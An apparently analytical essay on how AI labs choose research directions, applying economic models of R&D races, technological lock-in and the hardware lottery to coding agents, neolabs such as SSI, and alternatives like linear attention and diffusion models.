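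Coding agents can also speed up AI research by writing the software for experiments, which benefits a lab even if it never sells the agent. Anthropic spends most of its compute budget on R&D, so a small gain in research productivity could be worth a lot. Rivals do not share directly in that gain, which gives a lab another reason to favour coding over work whose benefits spread more widely.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether labs build coding agents for their own research or for revenue, because the same agent can serve both purposes. If labs regularly reserved their best coding agents for their own researchers for long periods before selling them, that would be evidence for the research motive. For now, the most plausible account is that easy grading drew the labs to both coding and mathematics, while revenue and their own research needs led them to invest heavily in coding.

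### When crowding could be efficient

The four-lab example assumes that a second solution to the same problem is worth nothing. If a second solution is worth a quarter as much as the first, and a third still adds nothing, the market's split of three and one and the even split both total 130. If the second is worth more than a quarter as much, the market's split is better.

A second proof of the same theorem is usually worth much less than a quarter of the first, but a second coding agent may be worth more because competition lowers prices. In the earlier example of an AI assistant, a second seller raised the total value by a third. Each new seller affects prices less than the one before, so this argument supports having two or three coding agents more strongly than having six.

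Now suppose that problem A is to build a coding agent that helps with later research. If any lab succeeds, every lab's chance of solving each problem in the next round rises from 0.5 to 0.6. With the labs evenly split between two new problems worth 100 and 60, the expected value of that round rises from 120 to 134.4. A third lab on A raises the chance that anyone builds the agent from 0.75 to 0.875, so it adds 0.125 × 14.4 = 1.8 to the expected value of the next round. That is less than the 2.5 that society loses because the third lab isn't on B. If the agent helps with two such rounds, the third lab adds 3.6, and society gains from having it on A.

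This calculation assumes that all the labs can use the agent, which would be false if its builder kept it secret. It also counts faster AI research as a benefit, which some people dispute.

The answer also depends on how broadly one defines a problem. One lab's agent might specialise in finding security flaws and another's in maintaining old business software, much as two drug companies can both work on cancer but on different types. The labs describe their training tasks too vaguely for outsiders to tell how much of the crowding would remain under a narrower definition.

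## Why leaders play safe and followers take risks

In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, two firms start from equal positions and choose their research projects once, whereas AI labs start from unequal positions and choose again every few months, knowing roughly who is ahead. In economists' models of long races, a leader usually prefers projects that are safe and similar to the follower's, while a follower prefers projects that are risky and different from the leader's.

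### What the leader can lose

An American football team that is losing with seconds left will often throw the ball as far as it can and hope somebody catches it. The pass usually fails, but the team was about to lose anyway. *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) applies this idea to research. In the model, two firms race over an unlimited number of periods, and each chooses between a low-variance and a high-variance way of moving forward. Cabral gives conditions under which the leader chooses the safe way and the follower the risky one.

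The argument depends on how profits change with the size of the lead. Suppose two labs compete to have the best model, and a "step" is several months of progress. A lab three steps ahead earns $10 billion a year, and a lab three steps behind earns nothing. The table shows what happens if a lab in some other position takes a gamble that is equally likely to move it one step forward or one step back.

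| Position | Profit if the gap stays the same | Average profit after the gamble | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps ahead | $9.5 billion | $9.0 billion | −$0.5 billion |
| One step ahead | $8.0 billion | $6.25 billion | −$1.75 billion |
| Level | $3.0 billion | $4.5 billion | +$1.5 billion |
| One step behind | $1.0 billion | $1.6 billion | +$0.6 billion |
| Two steps behind | $0.2 billion | $0.5 billion | +$0.3 billion |

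The lab that is two steps ahead already has nearly everything it could win, so a good result adds $0.5 billion and a bad one costs $1.5 billion. For the lab two steps behind, a good result adds $0.8 billion and a bad one costs only $0.2 billion. The gamble doesn't change either lab's average position, only the spread. (The table counts one year's profit, whereas the firms in the models look further ahead.)

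Anderson and Cabral's *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (2004; final version 2007) studies a similar race in continuous time. Firms can change the variance, but not the average, of their progress relative to each other, and there are limits to how much a firm can earn or lose. Patient firms play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind. Under a further condition, both firms take risks when neither is far ahead, and one soon becomes dominant.

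The "Level" row shows how this can happen. Two level labs undercut each other's prices and together earn $6 billion, but they would earn $9 billion if either were a step ahead. Both therefore gain on average from a gamble that breaks the tie. If their total profit were fixed, one lab's expected gain would be the other's expected loss, so they could not both want the gamble.

*Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* (1987) models a two-stage patent race in which the leader invests more than the follower. The follower is more likely to choose the riskier of two paths that need the same effort on average.

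### Gambling before giving up

Unlike real companies, followers in these races never run out of money. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) lets firms leave the race. Each firm pays a cost c for every year it stays and cannot return once it leaves. Safe research moves a firm forward at a steady speed of 1. Risky research has an average speed of 1 + π, with random ups and downs of size σ. The firm in front wins the prize P at a rate of λ per year.

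Liu finds that a follower always chooses the risky research, however low π is, until the gap becomes so large that it gives up. The leader never takes the risk if π is zero or less. It takes the risk in every position if

π/σ ≥ ½ × √(r + λ) × f(λP/c),

where r is the discount rate and f is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as the race becomes more profitable. Between these two cases, the leader takes the risk only when the follower is close to giving up, because a lucky result would then push it out of the race.

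For example, suppose the prize is worth $40 billion, staying in the race costs $3 billion a year, λ is 0.3, r is 0.1 and σ is 1. The leader would use the risky approach in every position only if it were at least 28 percent faster on average than the safe one. The follower would use it even if it were slower.

The larger the prize is relative to the cost, the further a follower can fall behind before it leaves the race. If investors expect advanced AI to be enormously valuable, many companies with little chance of winning may stay in and attempt long shots. Without a risky option, a follower would leave as soon as it fell even slightly behind.

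### Choosing a different path from the leader

A follower can also widen the range of possible gaps between itself and the leader by choosing a project whose success doesn't depend on the same things as the leader's. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) isolates this effect in a model where firms cannot change how much they spend. In each period, two firms simultaneously choose between two research paths, and a success raises a firm's quality by one step. Firms on the same path succeed or fail together, so the gap between them cannot change, while firms on different paths have independent results.

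Cabral's example is a laboratory choosing a type of ceramic for a superconductor, a material that carries electricity without resistance. A given ceramic will work or fail regardless of who tests it.

Suppose the better path has a 0.5 chance of success and the other has 0.4. If the leader takes the better path, the follower can join it and remain exactly as far behind, or take the other path with these possible results:

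| Result | Probability | What happens to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Only the follower succeeds | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | Shrinks by one step |
| Only the leader succeeds | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | Grows by one step |
| Both succeed or both fail | 0.5 | Stays the same |

On the weaker path, the follower falls another 0.1 steps behind on average. It should still leave the leader's path if it would gain more than one and a half times as much from catching up a step as it would lose from falling back one. With the profits in the earlier table, a lab one step behind gains $2 billion by catching up and loses $0.8 billion by falling back, so the weaker path raises its expected profit by $0.16 billion. The leader's expected profit falls by $0.55 billion, even though its average lead grows.

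The leader would therefore like to join the follower on the weaker path, where the gap could not change. But if the leader did that, the follower would move to the better path. Each firm has to be unpredictable, as in the game of matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. If both care only about the next round's profit, the leader takes the better path about 73 percent of the time and the follower about 31 percent. The gap grows by an average of 0.04 steps per round, a small case of what economists call increasing dominance.

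In Cabral's full model, firms also care about later rounds. Let v(s) be the average profit per period that a firm can expect from a lead of s steps, and let p(s) be its profit in the current period. Cabral fixes the two firms' total profit at 1, so the result cannot come from a large lead making the industry more profitable. When the paths are equally promising,

v(s) − ½[v(s − 1) + v(s + 1)] = (1 − δ)/(2δΦ) × [p(s) − v(s)].

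Here δ is the weight firms give to the future, and Φ is the chance that the gap grows by a step, which equals the chance that it shrinks by a step. A leader that is far enough ahead already earns the maximum, so p(s) is greater than v(s), or, as Cabral puts it, "things can only get worse". The right side is then positive, which means that the leader's position is worth more than the average of the positions on either side of it, so an even gamble would make the leader worse off. The signs are reversed for the follower, which would gain from the same gamble. The leader therefore wants Φ to be as small as possible and the follower wants it to be large, and Φ is zero when they share a path.

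If one path is slightly better, the leader chooses it more than half the time and the follower less than half. Cabral proves this for a leader that is far ahead, and shows that it can hold for a lead of any size if firms care very little or very much about the future and profits meet some further conditions. Firms on the same path don't need identical results, only results that are more correlated than those of firms on different paths. However, the leader's advantage might shrink if results were more correlated on the weaker path than on the better one.

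The argument fails when one path is much better than the other. In the example, the follower stays on the leader's path if the alternative's chance of success is below about 0.29. Both firms then use the same method because it is clearly the best available. This may be true of the dominant recipe in AI.

When the alternative is good enough, society benefits if the follower leaves the leader's project to pursue it, because the chance that at least one firm succeeds rises from 0.5 to 0.7. Firms that start level tend to choose projects that are too similar, but a firm that is behind has an additional reason to choose a different one. The leader wants to imitate the follower, however, which tends to make their projects more similar.

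### Covering a rival at sea

In a two-boat sailing race, the leading boat "covers" the one behind by following the same course, so that any change in the wind helps or hurts both. The boat behind tries to get away and find different wind. Cabral points out that the best strategy is much less obvious with more than two boats, and he suspects the same is true of research.

A leader pursuing one path cannot match two followers that go in different directions. A lab in second place has reason to differ from the first lab but also to resemble the third. The two-firm model also does not show whether several followers would spread across many alternatives or all choose the same one.

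A large AI lab has more ways to cover its rivals than a boat does. It can run a small project on each rival's idea, hire people who know about it or buy shares in the company. Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* reported in April 2025 that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had invested in Safe Superintelligence (SSI). If SSI's approach succeeds, Alphabet will share in the profits. But Alphabet may have just wanted a good investment, or a customer that needs a lot of computing power. According to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), Meta tried to buy SSI outright, and SSI declined.

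Cabral also expects the leader to be more secure if it can see the follower's choice before making its own, and less secure if the follower can see the leader's. In the example, a leader that sees the follower's choice copies it every time, and the gap never changes. A follower that sees the leader's choice always takes the other path, which raises its chance of catching up a step in a given round from about 13 percent to 20 percent. Its average position also worsens faster, because it is always on the weaker path. Secrecy about research therefore protects a leading lab partly by making it harder for other labs to deliberately choose a different path.

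### The neolabs

If the theory applies to AI, companies far behind the leaders should be the ones trying something else. Several neolabs appear to fit.

SSI has said little about its methods. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) reports that SSI has one goal, one product and one roadmap, and that it published no research in its first two years. Investors valued it at $5 billion in September 2024 and were discussing a valuation above $30 billion by February 2025, when Fortune (2025) noted that it had no revenue. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia made an investment in July 2026 that SSI called "substantial". Neither company disclosed the amount, but Globes puts it at about $5 billion and SSI's total funding at $7 billion. These figures must be rough, since SSI had already raised $3 billion before Nvidia's investment, which would make the total $8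 billion.

Flapping Airplanes, founded in late 2025, wants to train AI with less data and computing power. In October 2026 it raised $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation, four times its value in January, according to *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026). The next month Noeri, led by the Stanford professors Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin, raised $110 million for self-improving AI, according to *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI* (Dina, 2026). In early December, the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI relayed in *Startups* a Financial Times report that Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, had raised $1.2 billion for a company called Discovery Loop.

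| Neolab | Reported funding | Stated aim | Is it a different approach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | About $7 billion in total | Safe superintelligence | Probably, but its methods are secret |
| Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion | Faster scientific progress with AI | Unclear; it may be a different problem |
| Flapping Airplanes | $1 billion in its October 2026 round | Training with less data and compute | Yes, in its aims |
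| Noeri | $110 million | Self-improving AI for businesses | Unclear |

Other companies are pursuing world models, which learn to predict how a scene or situation will change. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and a long-standing critic of relying on language models, founded AMI Labs to develop them. Fei-Fei Li's World Labs works on models of three-dimensional spaces.

The amounts in the table total about $9.3 billion, less than Anthropic's estimated spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Judging by the number of start-ups would overstate the share of the industry's money that supports alternatives.

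The neolabs are also weaker evidence for the theory than they seem. In Cabral's model, a firm chooses a different path because it is behind. But many neolab founders left leading labs because they already had a different idea, and their companies were behind only because they were new. Sutskever might have pursued the same research at OpenAI if its managers had given him enough computing power.

A neolab may also become less unusual as it grows. When Nvidia invested, SSI announced that it would increase its compute tenfold within a year because "our research is worth scaling". Globes reported in August 2026 that investors were pressing for progress towards a product and that a first model was expected within days. According to rumours, the model could keep learning from what it read after its release, which would distinguish it from other companies' models. No release seems to have followed.

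### A leader that moved first, and followers that copied

The history of reasoning RL fits the theory less well. OpenAI was at or near the front when it released o1-preview, the first model of this kind, and its rivals adopted the same approach within months.

Advocates of the theory could reply in several ways. The race may have been close, in which case Cabral and Anderson's leader might also take risks. OpenAI may have had good evidence from small experiments, which would make reasoning RL resemble the high-return project that Liu's leader takes in every position. OpenAI also kept its existing method, because o1 added a stage of training to a pretrained model. If reasoning RL had failed, the company would have lost the money spent on it but could still have sold its other models. The firms in the theoretical models must choose one project at a time, so they cannot hedge in this way.

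All these replies are plausible, but together they make the theory hard to refute. They let its defenders count a leader that plays safe as support and explain a leader that takes risks by saying that the race was close or the new project was unusually good. To test the theory, someone would have to measure how close the race was and how good the project looked before knowing what the leader did.

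The followers' behaviour is a more serious problem for the theory. Meta and SpaceXAI have less computing capacity than OpenAI, so by Cabral's reasoning they have some reason to try a different approach. But both released new models in July 2026, at about the same time as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #77*), and neither has publicly abandoned the dominant recipe.

Some followers have taken risks within that recipe, as MiniMax did with linear attention. How many followers have taken a different path from the leaders depends on how "path" is defined. Many use a different type of attention, but hardly any of the established labs among them have chosen an approach other than large transformers.

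### Why a follower might imitate

Cabral assumes that a follower on the leader's path can never catch up. In AI it can, because a success is easier to repeat than to achieve the first time. Suppose the follower in the earlier example has some chance each round of closing the gap by copying, but only if it works on the leader's path. Taking the other path was worth $0.16 billion, and catching up a step is worth $2 billion, so the two choices are equally good if copying has an 8 percent chance of success, and imitation is better if the chance is higher. DeepSeek's quick response to o1-preview suggests that the real chance can be much higher than 8 percent.

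*Two Ways to the Top* (Andrews, 2016) models how the cost of catching up affects a firm's choice between a standard method and a "crazy" one that is less likely to succeed. The standard method becomes more expensive as a firm falls further behind, because the firm has more knowledge and skills to acquire, while the crazy method costs the same from any position. A follower that is far enough behind switches to the crazy method and doesn't switch back until it has a success.

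Andrews's main example is also from superconductors. In the mid-1980s, most specialists expected organic compounds to superconduct at higher temperatures than the materials then known. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at an IBM laboratory in Zurich, instead tried a class of minerals called perovskites and broke the temperature record by a wide margin. Neither was an expert in organic compounds, and learning that field well enough to compete would have taken them a long time, so they gave up relatively little by trying a strange idea.

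Suppose a breakthrough is worth $10 billion, the standard method has a 20 percent chance of producing it in a year, and the crazy method has a 5 percent chance and costs $300 million. The crazy method then has an expected profit of $200 million. The standard method has an expected payoff of $2 billion before costs, so a follower should keep using it unless it costs more than $1.8 billion.

In AI, open weights can keep the cost of the standard method low even for a company with little experience of pretraining. For example, the start-up Cognition trained its coding model SWE-2.1 with reinforcement learning on top of an open-weight Moonshot model, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Models & labs*. It didn't have to pay for its own pretraining. Matching the leaders in every respect still requires huge amounts of computing power, which may be why the founders of SSI and Flapping Airplanes chose other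 strategies. Imitating the leaders cheaply can also leave a company permanently a few months behind them. A company selling a low-priced coding agent may accept that, but one whose investors expect it to win the race may not.

In Andrews's model, making unusual research cheaper can unexpectedly lead both firms to do less research while the race is close. Falling far behind becomes less damaging, so a follower makes less effort to avoid it. The leader gains less from a large lead because a distant follower is a greater threat.

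A follower with existing customers has something to lose. Suppose that a lab one step behind the leader earns $2.5 billion a year because its model is cheaper and nearly as good. It would earn $3 billion if it drew level, but only $0.5 billion if it fell two steps behind, because customers would leave. Taking the weaker path would reduce its expected profit by $0.5 billion, so it should stay on the leader's path. By this reasoning, whether a lab gambles depends on its revenue as well as its rank. A company such as SSI, which has no revenue, can lose its investors' money but not sales. Meta can already use an adequate model in its products, so a failed gamble could cost it more.

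Investors can push a lab toward either risky or safe research. Those who funded SSI at a $32 billion valuation were paying for something other than an inferior version of ChatGPT, but investors who want a product soon give a lab reason to use a method that is known to work. Liu's follower can keep taking risks only as long as somebody pays the annual cost of staying in the race.

### What a fair test would need

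To test the theory, researchers would have to measure each lab's position as it stood before the lab chose its projects. Ranking labs by their current models would bias the result, because a follower whose gamble succeeds becomes a leader and one whose gamble fails may disappear. Looking only at today's leaders would then make it seem that leaders take the risks.

They would also need to know about projects that failed or never led to a release, and how much computing power each one received. Weightlifters announce the weight they will attempt, so anyone can see how much risk they took even if the lift fails, but AI labs mostly announce their successes. An experienced researcher could read the original proposals and rate how risky each project was, without knowing which lab proposed it or how it turned out.

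Researchers need to measure variance and correlation separately. They would estimate variance by comparing the results of many projects of the same kind, and correlation by checking whether two labs' projects tended to succeed and fail together.

Comparing neolabs with OpenAI would mix up the effect of being behind with the effect of being founded around an unusual idea. It would be better to follow the same lab as it gained or lost ground, and check whether its projects became more unusual after it fell behind. Researchers would have to account for changes in its budget, its revenue and the cost of copying, since any of these could also make its projects more unusual.

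There have probably been too few major changes of direction to test whether followers choose a different path more often than leaders. If leaders did so in 20 percent of decisions and followers in 40 percent, researchers would need about 80 independent decisions from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The move to reasoning RL was one such change, and the labs' responses to it were not independent.

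Smaller design choices are more numerous. Researchers could take the open-weight models released since 2024, rank their developers by performance before each release, and count how many features each new model shared with the best open-weight model at the time. This would test whether followers choose different designs, at least among companies that publish them. It would not show whether OpenAI, Anthropic and Google behave the same way, or whether a lab falling behind becomes more willing to abandon the transformer.

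## The pull of the dominant technology

A lab that wants to leave the dominant method of building models has to compete with what companies have already invested in it. Customers pay for models built this way, chips and software suit them, and engineers know how to train them. Economists have shown that such a technology can attract too much research even when everyone knows something else may eventually replace it.

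### Preparing for a market that does not exist yet

Until the 2000s, carmakers put almost all their research into petrol vehicles, although many people expected a large future market for alternatives. Acemoglu (2012) offers an explanation in *Diversity and Technological Progress*. An engineer who improved the electric car in 1990 could have sold few, and somebody else would probably have built a better one by the time buyers wanted them.

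In the simplest version of the model, a scientist divides one unit of time between the current technology and an alternative. An improvement to the current technology earns money at once. The alternative earns nothing in the first period, but with probability p it replaces the current technology in the second. Before the second period, there is also a probability v that another scientist builds on the improvement and takes the whole market. If one period's sales are worth 1, a success is worth this much to the scientist:

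current technology: 1 + (1 − p)(1 − v)

alternative: p(1 − v)

Society also benefits from the other scientist's work. If each improvement raises quality by a proportion λ, this benefit adds (1 − p)v(1 + λ) to the current technology's value to society and pv(1 + λ) to the alternative's. The table assumes that p is 0.8, λ is 0.5, and the chance of success rises with the square root of the time spent.

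| Chance that somebody else builds on the work (v) | Time the scientist gives the alternative | Time that would be best for society |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 39% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 45% |

When others are likely to build on an improvement, early work on the alternative technology is worth more to society but less to the scientist. The scientist risks losing the second period's income from either technology, but only the current one earns anything before then. The example favors early work because it assumes that nobody can make the later improvement unless the scientist has succeeded first.

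Acemoglu also builds a full model with many products and scientists, in which nobody works on alternatives at all. The proof that this is too little applies only if products switch to a new technology at a rate above

η/(ζγ),

where η is the rate at which scientists improve a product, γ is the quality of the neglected alternative relative to the current technology, and ζ is how much easier the alternative is to improve. Acemoglu assumes that ζγ is at most 1, so products must change technology at least as often as scientists improve them. (The two-period example needs no such condition because the first hours spent on a technology are the most productive.) AI doesn't obviously qualify. The transformer has lasted since 2017, while the labs release better models every few months.

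Secrecy also makes the argument weaker for AI than for patented inventions. A patent discloses how an invention works, whereas a lab that develops an alternative may be able to keep it secret until there is a market for it. If it does, society loses the improvements others would have made in the meantime.

### Researchers who disagree

Acemoglu suggests that differences between researchers can partly correct the problem. Some people are unusually good at working on the alternative, some believe that the change will come soon, and some just enjoy the work. In the full model, with everyone else on the current technology, a researcher motivated by profit will choose the alternative only if their rate of success there is more than

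(r + α + η)/(γα)

times their rate on the current technology. Here r is the discount rate and α is the rate at which products change technology. Suppose r is 5 percent a year, products change technology once in ten years and improve once a year, and the alternative is half as good as the current technology. The researcher would have to be 23 times as productive on the alternative. Few people are, so in practice much of the variety would have to come from people with unusual beliefs or little interest in profit.

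A profit-seeking company would assign such people to the current technology, but Acemoglu points out that society may be better off if they work on alternatives. He sees this as a reason to have universities and independent laboratories. Researchers who leave a large AI lab to start a company around their own idea have a similar effect, if investors share their optimism. However, growth could fall if disagreement led nearly half of all scientists to move to alternatives.

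### How an early lead can decide the outcome

Acemoglu's scientists neglect the alternative because they won't be paid for working on it. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) studies technologies that improve as more people use them, and finds that small accidents can decide which one becomes dominant.

An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), sets out the model in detail. Users arrive one at a time and permanently choose technology A or B. Half initially prefer A and half prefer B, but each adoption makes the chosen technology more attractive to everyone who arrives later. Suppose the users are AI developers, each developer's preferred technology starts at a value of 10 and the other at 7.5, and each adoption adds 1 to the value of the adopted technology.

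| Developer | Natural preference | Value of A | Value of B | Choice | A's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | A | 10 | 7.5 | A | 1 |
| 2nd | A | 11 | 7.5 | A | 2 |
| 3rd | B | 9.5 | 10 | B | 1 |
| 4th | A | 12 | 8.5 | A | 2 |
| 5th | A | 13 | 8.5 | A | 3 |
| 6th | B | 11.5 | 11 | A | 4 |

Once A is three adoptions ahead, even developers who prefer B choose A, and its lead can only grow. If the next four developers prefer B, B, B and A, the final count is nine for A and one for B. If the same ten developers arrive in the opposite order, B leads by three after the fifth choice and ends up with nine of the ten, even though each developer has the same preferences as before and chooses sensibly in both cases.

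The merits of the technologies still affect the odds. If B's supporters preferred it by 5.5 instead of 2.5, A would need a lead of six to win them over. B would then win two times out of three, and A would win the rest.

Reversing the outcome also becomes more expensive with time. In the first order, a subsidy of a little over 0.5 would have persuaded the sixth developer to choose B. After ten choices, it would take more than 5.5 to persuade another developer who prefers B.

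Arthur notes that both technologies can survive if the benefits of adoption eventually run out at different levels for each. Unlike the users in Arthur's model, AI developers can switch later, as MiniMax has done twice with attention. The model fits a commitment such as a chip design or a company's whole training system better than it fits the choice of one component.

### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, rather than because they are better. Her main example is deep learning. Researchers had invented most of its methods by the end of the 1980s, but the general-purpose processors of the time were bad at the matrix multiplications that neural networks need. The field took off after researchers found that graphics processing units (GPUs), designed for video games and films,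 did this work well. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, other researchers solved the same problem with two cores and four GPUs.

Software mattered too. For most of the period up to the mid-1990s, AI students had to learn LISP or Prolog, programming languages that suited systems based on logical rules but were awkward for neural networks.

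Hooker worries that specialised AI chips now make it "increasingly costly to stray off of the beaten path". She cites capsule networks, an unusual image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and Google's AI chips, which engineers had optimised for matrix multiplication.

This history also shows that a hardware lottery doesn't have to be permanent. Neural networks eventually won, after a delay of about three decades. When Hooker wrote, developing a new chip took two to three years and cost $30 million to $80 million. Even if the price has since risen several times over, it is far less than the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026. A leading lab could afford to develop a chip for an unusual idea, but it would first have to believe in the idea,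 and its only evidence may be a trial on unsuitable chips.

### What keeps the recipe in place

| Source of lock-in | How it favours the dominant recipe | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Designers optimise them for the calculations that transformers need | Large labs can pay for their own designs |
| Software | Full attention has fast, well-tested programs, and a new design needs its own | Some developers give theirs away |
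| Trained staff | Engineers have years of experience with failed transformer runs | AI coding agents can help with unfamiliar systems |
| Scaling laws | A lab can forecast what a larger model will gain | Small trial runs can produce a curve for an alternative |
| Customers | Existing products bring in money now | Most buyers don't care what is inside the model |

MiniMax's return to full attention in October 2025 is an example of several of these. *Why Did MiniMax M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* (2025) explains that kinds of attention that use less compute could not yet definitively beat full attention in a real product. According to LMSYS (2025), a new kind of attention needs good tests, data and infrastructure as well as a good algorithm. A newsletter, The Weekly Kaitchup, quotes the company's argument that scaling laws usually bring "safer, more predictable gains than swapping out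 attention". That is a sensible reason for one company to keep using full attention, but if every company does the same, nobody learns how well the alternatives scale.

In *Trouble in LA LA Land*, tscholak (2025) recalls that within days of MiniMax's decision "the internet was convinced" that efficient attention was dead. Tscholak, whose own team was building models that mix full and efficient attention, wrote that MiniMax had not said this.

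Moonshot went ahead with linear attention, but it had to write its own software. *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”* (Xu, 2026) describes FlashKDA, a set of programs that makes Moonshot's version of linear attention run fast on GPUs. Moonshot released it under a permissive licence, so the next developer can avoid much of that work. In Arthur's terms, the release gives linear attention some of the advantages of earlier adoption.

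### Whether AI research has narrowed

*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) used an algorithm to sort AI papers from a large preprint server into several hundred topics, then measured how evenly the papers were spread across the topics and how different the topics were from one another. By its main measures, variety rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising in about 2017. Results were less consistent for a measure that ignores the number of papers in each topic. The data end in August 2020, before most of the growth in large language models.

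Klinger and colleagues found that, in random samples of 1,000 papers, research involving companies covered a narrower range of topics than other research. The result was weaker when they compared individual organisations and adjusted for how much each one published. Fifteen of their eighteen estimates suggested that companies covered a narrower range, but only five were more than two standard errors from zero. Some of the organisations with the narrowest range were leading universities, including MIT and Stanford.

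*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the vocabulary of papers published between 2015 and 2025. Papers across computer science became steadily more alike over the decade, while mathematics and physics papers did not. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute this to computer science's concentration on deep learning and generative AI. The trend began long before ChatGPT and has slowed slightly since 2021.

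Measures like this can pick up changes in format as well as in content. Biomedical papers also seemed to be converging, but much of the effect disappeared when the researchers removed standard phrases about licences and authors' contributions. They did not make the same correction for computer science, where papers have also become more uniform in structure.

*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports that large language models overtook reinforcement learning as the most common topic at the main AI conferences in 2024 and were the subject of about 1,300 papers there in 2025. Since 2017, one conference on language processing has had 892 papers on large language models and 262 on neural machine translation, once a central problem of the field.

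Together, these studies make it fairly clear that published research has concentrated on language models. They are weaker evidence of whether researchers are pursuing the same approach. A paper that tests language models for bias and one that replaces their attention mechanism would count as the same topic, while a new translation method could be counted under a different topic even though it may well be a language model. The leading labs also keep much of their work secret, so the counts mostly cover research done elsewhere.

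### The alternatives in 2026

Linear attention has come furthest. Like state-space models, which belong to the same family, it updates a fixed-size memory as it processes input. *HydraHead* (2026) explains that hybrid models keep full attention in some layers because such a memory loses details.

Hybrids now compete near the frontier. Raschka notes that Kimi K3 is essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear, with 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly 60 times Kimi Linear's 48 billion. Xu (2026) reports in *最像DeepSeek的Kimi K3，没有复制关键一击* that when Moonshot launched K3 in July 2026, it came third on Artificial Analysis's index of many tests, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The ranking shows that a developer can drop full attention from most layers and still build one of the best models. It doesn't show that linear attention is better than full attention, because K3 differs from its rivals in many other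 ways. Tencent Technology puts K3's gain in training efficiency at nearly 2.5 times, but attributes it to a combination of changes.

Switching may also become cheaper. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) studies how to convert a trained transformer into a hybrid, so that a lab doesn't have to pay for pretraining again. The difficulty is deciding which layers should keep full attention, since there are about 850 million ways to choose ten layers out of 40. A follow-up, *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026), looks for the choice of layers that performs best after some further training.

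Diffusion language models depart from the recipe in a different way. They start with a masked or scrambled passage and fill in many tokens at once over several rounds, instead of writing one token after another. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that hardware built for transformers could hold them back. But many diffusion models use a transformer to fill in the text, so this hardware is less of a handicap for them than it was for capsule networks. In 2025, Chinese researchers trained LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model that was competitive with Meta's Llama 3 of the same size. That result is encouraging, but K3 is about 350 times larger than LLaDA, and none of the large open-weight models compared earlier uses diffusion to generate text.

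World models are harder to compare with language models at equal scale because they do a different job. Researchers might judge a world model by how well it predicts a video or helps a robot move, and coding tests measure neither. A world model could be much better than a language model at controlling a robot and still be of no use to a company that sells coding agents.

Continual learning means that a model keeps learning after its release. Hooker notes that neural networks often get worse at an old task when they train on new data. This problem, called catastrophic forgetting, is the main obstacle to continual learning. Developers partly avoid it by letting models take in very long texts, up to a million tokens in K3's case. The model can then use what it reads during a task, but its parameters stay the same.

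Hybrids have succeeded in a test at full size and diffusion models in one at small size, while the other two have no comparable result. Hybrids also depart least from the dominant recipe. K3 still relies on large-scale pretraining and reinforcement learning, so it shares any limits they have. Continual learning might likewise become another stage of that recipe rather than replace it.

### A recipe that keeps working

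The best argument against the worry about lock-in is that the labs stay with the recipe because it keeps producing better models. People have doubted for years that this would continue. In 2020, Hooker wrote that the returns to adding parameters were falling in many areas. She cited an image-recognition network that nearly doubled in size while its accuracy rose only from 78.8 to 80 percent. Training GPT-3 had cost an estimated $12 million, and she compared trying to reach human intelligence this way to building "a ladder to the moon".

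The recipe was still producing progress in late 2026. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gain equaled about four months of progress at that rate. AI systems also proved the Riemann hypothesis and settled VP ≠ VNP that month.

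Some of the doubts concern things the index does not measure. Hooker asked how much performance improves for a given increase in resources. Anthropic's compute spending has been rising about fourfold a year, so steady gains on the index could coincide with falling returns per dollar, though cheaper chips and better algorithms complicate the calculation. Sutskever complained that models generalise worse than people, and a model can improve on many tests without closing that gap.

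The recipe has also changed, since reasoning RL became part of it only after o1. Someone who predicted in 2023 that progress from pretraining alone would stall could claim to have been partly right. If every successful addition counts as part of the recipe, no result could show that the recipe had failed. A fair forecaster would have to define in advance which changes count as a new approach. By the definition used here, the public evidence shows no sign of a stall, although the leading labs don't disclose the designs of their best models.

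### What success does not prove

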